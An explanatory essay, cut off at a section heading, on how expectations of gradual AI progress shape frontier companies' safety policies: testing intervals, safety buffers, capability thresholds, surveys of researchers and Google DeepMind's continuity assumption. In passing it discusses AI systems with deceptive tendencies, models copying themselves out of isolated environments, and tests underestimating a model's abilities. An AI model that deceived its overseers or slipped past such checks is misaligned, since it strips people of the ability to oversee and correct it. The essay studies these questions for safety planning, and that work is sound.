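# How engineers' expectation of gradual progress shapes safety practice inside AI companies

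## What gradual progress means and how a belief about it can reach a safety rule

Gradualism is the expectation that the capabilities of AI systems will grow without large sudden jumps, though they may still grow quickly. The companies that build the most capable models, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, test them for dangerous abilities at intervals, so they need some view on whether progress will be gradual to decide how much could change between tests. A company that expects small steps can test less often and put off some expensive protections. If it is wrong, its staff may be using a model with a dangerous ability before anyone has tested for it.

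### Slow, smooth in time, smooth in inputs

People who call AI progress gradual may mean that it is slow, so society has decades to adapt. They may mean that it is smooth over calendar time, so a chart of ability against date shows no sudden rise. Or they may mean that it is smooth relative to inputs, so ability stays on trend as developers add computing power, data and research effort, however quickly or slowly they add them.

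One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. Suppose a company that normally multiplies its computing power by ten each year does so in one month, and ability follows computing power as before. A chart of ability against computing power shows no break, but a chart against dates shows a sudden jump. Conversely, if hardware stalls for a year and a new training method makes up the difference, progress looks steady by the calendar even though ability per unit of computation has risen sharply.

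Smooth progress can also be very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the one next to it. The essay discusses researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year. How gradual progress looks also depends on what is measured. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines an economy in which AI improves steadily but makes up too small a share of output to show in the total until it is close to transforming everything. The change would look sudden to an economist watching national accounts but gradual to an engineer watching the models.

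A company that wants to schedule tests by inputs needs a single measure of them, usually effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computation, a training run that uses it counts double. A sudden algorithmic discovery therefore raises effective compute sharply. A company that tests after a set amount of growth in effective compute will test again soon after the discovery, if it has noticed the gain, while a company that tests by the calendar may not. One weakness of the measure is that researchers estimate efficiency gains from model performance, which is also what the trend is supposed to predict, so a believer in continuity can redescribe some jumps in performance as large increases in inputs.

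### Where the dispute came from

The argument is older than today's language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, made a detailed case for a sudden "takeoff", the passage from modest AI to AI far beyond human ability. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) asked how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. It introduced the question with the first nuclear pile, built in Chicago in 1942, in which each neutron led on average to *k* new ones. With *k* at 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay, and Enrico Fermi's team could shut it down after 28 minutes. These delayed neutrons were about 0.6% of the total. Had *k* been 1.0006 without counting them, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky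 said he was not arguing by analogy, and he based his case about AI chiefly on human evolution. He argued that our ancestors' large gains in cognition did not take exponentially more evolutionary effort, and that humans then produced science and computers without being able to enlarge or speed up their own brains. An AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms, so he expected its growth curve to rise far more sharply.

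Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the opposing case in 2018. He argued that a slightly worse version of most things people want to build is easier to build and almost as useful, so somebody will build it first. Very powerful AI should therefore already be transforming the economy before incredibly powerful AI arrives. As a test of this view, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it doubled over any one-year period. Even a four-year doubling would be fast by ordinary standards. Christiano thought evolution was a poor guide to AI progress because natural selection did not select apes for usefulness, whereas engineers are trying to make AI useful. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that one can always find something that changes continuously, but the results people care about need not. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo added little to existing techniques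 and still broke the trend in computer Go. Much of the disagreement is about whether a small difference in technology makes only a small difference in the world.

### How smooth growth can look sudden

Language models have provided evidence of both gradual and abrupt progress. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes how a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a predictable curve as developers add computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Particular skills can still arrive abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. The paper compares this to weather, which is harder to predict for a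 given day than for a season, and warns that harmful abilities absent from small models might also appear abruptly in large ones.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If a task needs 20 steps in a row, one mistake can ruin the whole task. When the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes such a task without a mistake with probability *p*²⁰. The last column below gives the number of steps the same model could complete half the time.

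| Reliability per step | Success on a 20-step task | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1% | about 3 steps |
| 90% | about 12% | about 7 steps |
| 98% | about 67% | about 34 steps |
| 99% | about 82% | about 69 steps |

Raising each step's reliability from 80% to 90% raises the success rate on the full task by eleven points. Raising it from 90% to 98% adds another fifty-five. Someone who tests only the full task, once when step reliability is 80% and again when it is 98%, sees success go from almost never to two times in three and may well suspect a breakthrough, although tracking the individual steps would show an ordinary improvement.

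The last column uses a formula derived by Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The task length at which a model succeeds with probability *s* is roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is its reliability per step. Raising that reliability from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the length of task a model can manage. The testing organisation METR uses a better-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In METR's data up to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. Sinha and colleagues show that ever smaller gains in reliability per step are enough to sustain exponential growth of that kind.

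The formula assumes that reliability stays constant through a task and that models never correct themselves, but the same researchers found that real models violate the first assumption. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best one in the main experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. This was partly because models made more errors once the context contained their own earlier errors. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this effect. The table therefore shows the shape of the curve but is unreliable for forecasting how any particular model will perform.

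*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) tested whether all-or-nothing scoring explained the sudden skills that other researchers had reported. When the team rescored the GPT-3 family's answers to arithmetic problems by how far each was from correct, the sudden rise became smooth. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but asked many more questions, small models that had seemed unable to solve the problems were right slightly more often than chance. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) adds that earlier studies often had only about five models across a huge range of sizes. With more models in between, the jumps became steep S-shaped curves, and results from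 models that barely beat chance were often enough to forecast the steep part.

The work of Schaeffer and colleagues on scoring probably accounts for most of the reported jumps, but some may be real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong marks on multiple-choice exams with the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to climb only once the model's loss had fallen past a certain point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) finds that several continuous measures of small models' output shift abruptly together, which is hard to attribute to one badly chosen score. The textbook-style survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of such abilities as contested.

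The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for safety, since an attack on a computer network that fails at the nineteenth of twenty steps may do little harm, while one that succeeds may do a great deal. Gradual progress on the individual steps gives a company warning only if the company measures that progress.

### What a safety policy contains

The safety policies of frontier AI companies owe much to a design that METR, then called ARC Evals, published in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under this design, a developer states which abilities its current protections can handle, how it will look for early signs of abilities beyond those, and what it will do if it finds them, including whether it is prepared to pause. For example, if a model could guide would-be terrorists through laboratory work on biological weapons, its developer could not safely build it without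 security strong enough to prevent its theft, and could not safely deploy it, even to the company's own employees, without restrictions on use.

Such a policy depends on its dangerous-capability tests, and a weak test can make a strong model look safe. The effort to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation. METR (2024) cautions that testers can easily get a misleading result without deliberate elicitation, and that even with some effort they may not know what other methods would bring out. The method can make a large difference. In the running-total experiment, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, failed at even four steps when it had to answer at once, while R1, the version trained to reason first, managed more than 100. A developer that tests a model and later improves it through further training may therefore be relying on an out-of-date result. METR has outlined research into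 how large a "safety margin" developers should leave for such improvements.

An expectation of gradual progress first affects how often a company tests its models. The evaluation interval is the time, or the growth in effective compute, that the company allows between full tests. Between tests the company relies on the last result, which it can do only if it thinks it knows roughly how much the model's abilities could have changed since then.

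The same forecast sets the safety buffer, the distance between the level at which a test raises an alarm and the level the company judges dangerous. The buffer *B* must satisfy *B* ≥ *g* × Δ + *e*, where Δ is the interval between tests, *g* is the fastest growth in ability that the company thinks possible per unit of interval, and *e* is the amount by which its tests may underestimate the model. The company chooses Δ and can study *e*. But *g* is a prediction about models that do not exist yet, so a gradualist and someone who expects jumps will choose very different values for it. The scale used to measure ability matters as well. On the 20-step task, a buffer of 15 percentage points would have covered the improvement from 80% to 90% reliability per step but would have fallen far short of the improvement from 90% to 98%.

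Capability thresholds, the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, depend on a subtler assumption about the order in which abilities appear. A company can treat a milder ability as a warning of a dangerous one only if the milder one comes first, and early enough for the company to act. This applies Christiano's point about slightly worse versions to hazards. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, relies on something close to it in *RSPs are pauses done right*. In his account of how responsible scaling policies (RSPs) could succeed, companies at first rely almost entirely on tests showing that models are too weak to do something like seize control, because nobody yet knows how to test reliably whether a more powerful model is safe. The approach works as long as the tests detect when models are no longer too weak.

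A deployment gate is a condition that a model must meet before the company releases it or uses it internally. Gradualism can make a gate easier to pass. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, the last model's record in public use is evidence about the next, and the company may reasonably require less new testing. Gradualism also affects where the company puts the gate. A gate only at public release does not cover internal use, and a company will worry less about that gap if it expects no surprises from a newly trained model.

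Preparedness commitments are a company's published promises about what it will do before or when a danger appears. A promise to build protections once warning signs appear assumes that enough months will pass between the warning and the danger. METR acknowledged that protections against the most extreme abilities might require basic scientific advances that take a long and unpredictable time. Even if progress followed its trend in effective compute perfectly, the danger could arrive before the protections were ready if companies were adding compute fast enough.

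### How to tell whether the belief mattered

The best evidence that a belief did shape a rule, and not just that it could have, is a document in which the company gives the belief as its reason for the practice. Google DeepMind has put an assumption of this kind in writing. A rule whose numbers make sense only if the belief is true, such as a long testing interval combined with a small buffer, is weaker but still useful evidence. One can test this by asking whether a company with the same budget that expected jumps would have picked the same numbers. The weakest evidence is that the belief and the practice are found in the same company.

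The origin of responsible scaling policies shows why the distinction is needed. METR credits Christiano, the best-known defender of continuous takeoff, with much of their intellectual content and design, but his role doesn't show that gradualism produced them. METR's stated case for the policies is that they should appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it too early to worry, because both can agree to decide based on test results. The connection to gradualism therefore belongs in the weakest grade, since it shows only that the same person held the belief and helped design the policies.

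Other causes can produce the same rules. Careful elicitation takes skilled people and computing time, so a company might space out its tests to save money, whatever it believes about jumps. Competition particularly affects what companies promise. METR itself proposed that developers might reserve the right to continue past their own limits if rivals' continued scaling posed an unacceptable risk and other remedies had failed, provided they openly admitted that continuing was no longer safe. Commercial pressure favours early release, and it can also influence the belief in gradual progress. Ganguli and colleagues observed that predictable scaling makes large models a safer investment, which gives a company a financial reason to find smooth curves persuasive. Laws can require companies to run a test or publish a policy even if their engineers disagree completely about the future.

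These causes often act together, and a company that wants to test less to cut costs will find gradualism a convenient justification. Looking at when a company changes its rules can help separate the causes. A rule based on an expectation of gradual progress should tighten when a model performs well above the trend, even if testing costs the same. If cost is the real reason, the interval between tests should instead change with the price and effort of testing. A company responding to competition will tend to revise its promises when a rival moves ahead, and one responding to law will tend to revise them around the time a law takes effect.

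## What people inside AI companies expect

Very few studies have asked staff at frontier AI companies how they expect AI to improve. The most direct evidence comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), who interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven of the 25 worked at a frontier company, which the study defines as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and four more had previously worked at one. The others were nine academics, three people from elsewhere in the technology industry and two from nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether AI systems will take over AI research and how that would affect the pace of progress, which is a narrower subject than AI progress in general. People who believe in a sudden takeoff expect it to come at about that point, so the question is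 a good test of how far someone's expectation of gradual progress extends.

### A step-by-step path

Seventeen participants described much the same sequence. AI first makes human researchers faster, mainly by writing code. Later it handles pieces of research under human direction, and eventually runs complete projects by itself. One company researcher thought a model that is very good at coding would need only a little more work to become very good at machine-learning research.

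The interviewers also asked whether participants saw a clear, continuous trajectory towards automated research. Company researchers mostly did, and thought incremental improvements would be enough. Academics gave more varied answers and more often saw major obstacles that only a new idea could remove. Former company researchers gave mixed answers. There were exceptions among both academics and current company researchers. A professor gave one of the fullest descriptions of the clear path, in which AI keeps searching through the many choices that go into building a model, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. A current company researcher called the alternative, in which progress depends on a new idea, a "quantum leap".

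Most of the company researchers interviewed thought small improvements would be enough to automate research, but the interviews did not establish how many of them had ruled out a jump. A researcher who thinks existing methods will suffice can still expect a jump rather than gradual progress once AI does most of the work. An academic who thinks progress will stall until somebody has a new idea may also expect a jump when the idea arrives.

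The clearest gradualist in the study was a company researcher who objected to the "all or nothing" picture, in which automated research doesn't exist until one day somebody gets it working. The change seemed "much more gradual" to this researcher, and more like an increase in the supply of labour than a single event.

Few participants assumed that gradual progress would be safe. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen worried that AI would develop too fast for people to understand or control it, which could happen without a sudden jump.

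Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, while a fifth expected public release. The most common reason for expecting secrecy was competitive advantage, followed by the scarcity of computing power, since a company that sells access to a model has less left for its own research. If the participants who expect secrecy are right, progress that looks gradual to staff could look sudden to everyone else, because outsiders would see only the occasional release. A forecasting researcher in the study said that heavy internal use of very advanced systems, without release, would be a sign of a fast takeoff.

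The interviews also covered "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when a model crosses them. A capability threshold in a company's safety policy is a milder version of the same idea. Participants disagreed about whether red lines would work. One company researcher thought that AI might reach almost any threshold chosen today and that people would then find it was not a big deal. Someone who expects gradual progress has a natural reason to think this, since no level of capability would look very different from the ones just before and after it. But Field and colleagues attribute the doubts partly to uncertainty about how AI will develop, which is different from confidence that it will develop smoothly. Several doubters preferred mandatory reporting and monitoring, which makes sense whether someone is uncertain about AI's path or expects it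 to be gradual.

### Why company researchers and academics disagree

Participants offered several explanations for the divide. A former company researcher thought first-hand experience mattered most, because people inside the companies remember what models could do two and four years ago, and remember the arguments that progress was about to stop, which turned out to be false. Others pointed to selection, because academics who believe strongly in the technology often leave to join a company. More sceptical participants noted that the companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate.

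Workplace culture reinforces these expectations. Every participant at a frontier company said that people at work regularly discussed AI improving AI, and two said that leaders encouraged these discussions. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being ridiculed as crackpots, and a professor described scepticism as a habit that academia rewards.

Experience is the only one of these explanations that gives an outsider a reason to share the companies' view. Selection and investor pressure would produce the same agreement among company researchers whether or not they were right. Someone who has watched a trend hold for five years has good grounds for expecting it to hold next year, but the two sides disagree about what happens once AI systems do most of the research, and in 2025 nobody had yet seen that stage. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario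 Analysis* (2026) warns that much of the evidence on AI's contribution to AI research comes from the companies' own researchers, who have an incentive to emphasise it, while the most informative data, such as internal productivity figures, stays inside the companies.

The study is also small, and its sample was not meant to be random. The team invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven agreed. Seven came from searches for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight from conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations. The sample therefore favours people who had already thought about AI that improves AI. One author alone developed the categories for the analysis, so it is unclear whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped to classify the transcripts for the charts,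 including the one that compares company and academic views of the path ahead. Because there are only seven current company researchers, reclassifying one changes that group's result by 14 percentage points. Field and colleagues say they do not claim to have found a consensus among AI researchers.

### Smooth and explosive at once

One company researcher held both expectations. For planning, the researcher assumed that models' time horizons would keep doubling about every four months. Five more doublings would bring them to 40 hours, so, the researcher said, "you can put it on a calendar". Yet the same researcher called the arrival of self-improving AI an event horizon, beyond which it was impossible to see.

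The researcher placed a threshold between the two, at the point where models can judge the quality of their own answers well enough that human time is no longer the main constraint on research. Crossing it changes the rate of improvement, even if ability doesn't jump, and a modest change in that rate can eventually make an enormous difference.

Suppose some measure of ability doubles in four months. In one case, every later doubling also takes four months. In the other, AI speeds up research a little each time, so each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. The 80% is invented for illustration.

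| Time elapsed | Doublings at a constant pace | Doublings at a quickening pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | about 1.6 |
| 12 months | 3 | about 4.1 |
| 18 months | 4.5 | about 10.3 |

After six months, a test could hardly distinguish the two cases. After 18 months, the accelerating case is ahead by a factor of more than fifty, although its curve has no break. A company that set its evaluation interval from the first six months of data would have a dangerous plan if progress were accelerating, though the same plan would be reasonable in the other case.

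The quickening case cannot continue for ever, because it would require infinitely many doublings within 20 months. The dispute is over what will slow it down and how soon. Compute came up as a limit in 11 of the interviews, and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between carrying out research and knowing which ideas are worth pursuing, and often expected AI to find the second harder. If they are right, the need for human judgement could limit the pace long after AI has taken over the coding and the experiments.

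The company interviews best fit a picture of smooth progress that may become explosively fast. All but two of the 25 participants were willing to discuss an "intelligence explosion" as the natural consequence of automating AI research, though they differed widely about its timing and speed. Such an explosion is compatible with gradualism, since each step can still follow from the inputs that went into it.

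### What the larger surveys asked

Much larger surveys exist, but company staff make up only part of their samples. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The survey asked them to imagine that machines can already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked them to judge the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave about even odds that this argument was broadly correct.

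That question is about acceleration. A tenfold increase over five years requires the rate of progress to rise by about 58% a year, which is extraordinary but can happen without a sudden jump. Two further questions were about what would follow the arrival of such machines. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of their arrival, and an 80% chance that it would within 30. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians were 10% and 60%. Most respondents took an explosion seriously but did not expect it to follow immediately.

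The survey also asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much of various inputs, such as researcher effort, funding and training data. Respondents thought all of them had mattered substantially, and gave most weight to the falling cost of computing. These answers fit the view that progress follows inputs, although so many respondents answered either 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

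These answers are a weak guide to what frontier companies' staff believe. The response rate was 15%, and in samples of people who did and did not respond, industry workers were only 61% as common among the respondents. "Industry" also includes many firms that build no frontier models. The answers also depended a good deal on how the questions were worded. Respondents who were asked for the year in which machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task gave a date about 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by fixed dates gave answers that implied 34 years. Opinions may also have changed a lot since 2023, when AI systems could do far less programming on their own.

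In a smaller pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a more precise question about acceleration. The participants were 8 people experienced in AI or in forecasting it and 10 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting on general questions. They estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. The median estimate was 20% among the AI experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

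Participants in the pilot then estimated how particular test results would change these forecasts. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the two groups' medians would nearly converge, at 20.5% and 18%. Success at day-long research tasks would change the forecasts little, because many participants already expected it by 2027. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration was most likely in improvements made after a model's initial training, and unlikely in the growth of physical computing power. That would be a problem for a company that schedules tests by the size of its training runs, because the fastest gains might come from elsewhere.

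METR calls the results only suggestive, and they are weak evidence of what company staff in particular expect. The sample does not represent AI experts in general. The organisers chose experts with experience in machine-learning research or AI forecasting. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three others had done machine-learning research.

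Even people who expect smooth progress can badly misjudge its speed. In a later survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Results that appeared soon after the survey closed suggested that these forecasts were far too low. Underestimating the speed of smooth progress can leave a safety buffer too small, just as a sudden jump can.

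*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), the newest large survey, compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. It sampled 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, according to Zhou (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

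A Korean summary of the same survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), also reports the economic growth these beliefs imply. When the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median staff member's answers implied American growth of 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4%. An economy growing at 17.1% a year doubles in about four and a half years, close to the four-year doubling in Paul Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff. The comparison is loose because the growth figure comes from a model and covers one country in one year. The survey asked how far AI would advance and how it would affect work, so the answers don't show whether staff expect smooth progress.

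Public protest by staff is similarly hard to interpret, because most of the protesters seem worried about speed, and people can worry about speed whether they expect a jump or a steep, smooth climb. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, on the July 2026 letter from AI company employees. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the rush towards superintelligence (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). That month Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote of wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast (Slashdot, 2026, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*).

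### What company leaders have said

Company leaders describe a similar path and are more willing to give dates for it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2026 essay that AI's abilities had risen smoothly and without pause. OpenAI expressed a related view in a 2025 statement about learning from each release.

The fullest account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from 2026. It argues that paradigm-shifting ideas, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress between them is incremental, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic concludes that because AI is now very good at this routine work, progress should speed up and the gains should compound. If research depended mainly on rare insights, an AI that could only carry out other people's ideas would help much less. The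 claim that progress comes in small steps thus supports both parts of the insiders' view, that progress will be smooth and that it may be explosively fast.

Automating AI research would not necessarily speed up progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that if further gains are becoming harder to find, companies might need more automation just to maintain the present pace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model, however quickly an AI can write the code. Anthropic allows that more compute and data might never produce good research judgement, and that its exponential curves might eventually level off. It thinks this unlikely, mainly because every ability it can measure has so far followed the same curve.

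However, Anthropic reports that the doubling time for time horizons has already fallen from seven months to about four. Over a six-month gap between tests, the length of task a model can manage grows by a factor of 1.8 at the old rate and 2.8 at the new one. A policy designed for the old rate could therefore fall behind even if no single model made a surprising leap.

Anthropic also gave the US government an unusually specific forecast in March 2025. It put the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that the wording varied. In a blog post, Anthropic said it expected such systems by then, but in the formal submission it said only that they could emerge that soon.

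The essay estimated what the forecast would require if Anthropic expected reasonably smooth progress and no massive breakthrough. In that scenario, AI makes the company's research engineers about 1.3 times as fast in October 2025, almost 3 times as fast by June 2026 and 5 times as fast by September. It takes over research engineering entirely by December, and powerful AI arrives in March 2027, with each stage helping to produce the next. The author thought this timeline was far too fast and put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, partly because it would probably need an algorithmic breakthrough of a kind that comes roughly once a decade. The forecast can therefore seem steep but continuous to people who expect AI to greatly speed up its own development, while those who expect a smaller effect see it as a bet on a sudden jump.

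Progress has since outpaced the author's trend line, which implied that models would manage 16-hour tasks half the time by the end of 2026. The company researcher who assumed a doubling every four months would have predicted about the same. According to Anthropic, METR had found by the middle of that year that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. This does not prove Anthropic's forecast right, since success on software tasks is a long way from matching Nobel Prize winners across most fields. The forecast is still in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli disagrees, arguing that faster AI research is weak evidence that AI will master fields where data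 is harder to collect.

In late 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had an internal goal of automated AI research by March 2028 and that it might be quite wrong about the date.

Leaders' statements are a poor substitute for a survey of their staff. Leaders speak for companies that need investors and customers, and their views may be unusual even within those companies. Redwood Research's author knew of nobody else at Anthropic who expected powerful AI as soon as Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark did, though many there expected it only somewhat later.

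### Almost nobody has asked the engineers

Researchers have rarely asked engineers, as distinct from research scientists and executives, whether they expect AI progress to be smooth. The 11 current and former company staff whom Field and colleagues interviewed were all research scientists. Grace and colleagues surveyed people who publish papers, which many engineers at AI companies never do. Anthropic published the findings of its large staff survey for employees as a single group. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic thought was somewhat too high.

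METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026, but it studied how they used AI tools and how much value they gained from them.

Engineers may well believe in gradual progress more strongly than the scientists do. They do most of the work of scaling up, finding what breaks and fixing it, and people who spend their days on small repairs may naturally think that progress consists of them. But they also see first-hand how quickly AI is taking over their own tasks, which could have the opposite effect. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Nobody has published data that would settle the question, so any claim about what engineers expect has to rely on what their scientific colleagues say and on the assumptions in companies'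 policies.

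## Google DeepMind's written assumption that progress will be continuous

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without severely harming humanity. It defines AGI as a system that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The plan depends on several assumptions about the future of AI. One, called approximate continuity, is the fullest statement an AI company has published of the view that progress will be gradual.

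Google DeepMind assumes that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. The assumption does not cover how fast capabilities will rise in calendar time. A footnote adds that a drastic enough acceleration relative to inputs would also count as a jump, for example if a tenfold increase in computing power suddenly produced about five times the usual improvement.

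Shah and colleagues also think it plausible that very powerful AI will exist by 2030 and that AI will speed up its own development, so the plan assumes that progress will be continuous but allows that its pace could be explosive. Samuel Albanie, a core contributor to the paper, discussed the two ideas together in a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP.

### What continuity lets the company postpone

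Shah and colleagues would expect to have missed some major problem if AI went in a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete. They do not expect such a step, so they think Google DeepMind can test its safety methods on each generation of models and discover mistaken assumptions along the way. The methods also need to work only on systems that could plausibly appear "during the next several scales", rather than on arbitrarily powerful ones.

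For example, the company can improve its detection of misuse as models get better at hacking, and strengthen models' isolated environments before any model can copy itself out. It can leave other problems for later, including new risks from superintelligence. Rohin Shah, the lead author, heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In a transcript posted as *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, he says his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead.

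*Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two opportunities that human overseers would have if progress is continuous but not if it truly jumps. First, AI systems would at some point have deceptive tendencies but be bad at deceiving people, and researchers could use that period to test their ideas and convince sceptics. Second, overseers could notice a critical measure rising more steeply and slow down.

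Google DeepMind's researchers give continuity as their reason for limiting the safety plan, which is direct evidence that the belief shaped safety practice. They also write that less predictable progress requires wider safety margins, and that adequate protection would be economically infeasible if progress were completely unpredictable. A company might therefore assume continuity partly because it cannot afford to prepare for unpredictable progress.

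### Which surprises the plan can absorb

Shah and colleagues can accept sudden improvements that are not too large, frequent or general.

Under the limit on size, a model must not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step. This protects the company from a dangerous ability appearing without an unreliable version first. The harms of most concern in the paper require complex plans, which in turn require reliability, as in the earlier 20-step example. The protection is weaker when an attacker can try repeatedly and tell which attempts worked. At a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success.

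The limit on how often surprises occur protects the company's staff and budget. Each surprise may need an emergency effort, and the authors think Google DeepMind can manage a few at reasonable expense. A long run of them could exhaust the staff who respond, even if none was very serious.

The limit on generality protects against a model gaining all the abilities a harmful project needs at once. If only its knowledge of chemistry improves sharply, poor planning may still hold it back. But once a model has every other ability that an attack requires, a narrow improvement can remove the last obstacle, so the company has to know which of these abilities its models still lack.

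The paper gives no numerical limit on how many surprises are acceptable or how broad they can be. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asked in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a largely admiring review, what would count as too large, too frequent or too general, and how heavily Google was relying on the answer.

### Jumps in other technologies

Shah and colleagues argue that large jumps are rare wherever many people are trying hard to improve something. AI has thousands of researchers and billions of dollars a year, spread across many subproblems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If they are alternative routes to the same gain, total progress is the sum of many contributions, and good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Researchers also take the easiest gains first, which makes a single transforming insight harder to find.

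The luck cancels out more when the lines of research are more independent. If 100 equally important lines succeed or fail independently, their average varies only a tenth as much as any one of them. If their results have a correlation of just 0.2, the average still varies almost half as much. Google DeepMind expects the lines to be only partly independent. For example, a new training method that helped all of them would make their results rise together.

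Google DeepMind's paper cites historical evidence from a 2021 search by Grace and others for cases of extremely rapid technological progress. The search found several jumps that, on at least one measure, equaled more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Given the breadth of the search, Grace concluded that the base rate was fairly low and that the arguments for AI being different were unconvincing, though not decisively so. This supports a low probability for any given jump, but it is less reassuring about severe harm, because a single jump of that size could make a plan designed for the next several increases in scale fail.

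Shah and colleagues exclude a change of paradigm from the argument because one would require them to reconsider their whole approach. Even within the current paradigm, a radically different training technique could follow a new scaling curve that starts well above the old one. They think this is unlikely but do not rule it out.

### Broad benchmarks and narrow dangers

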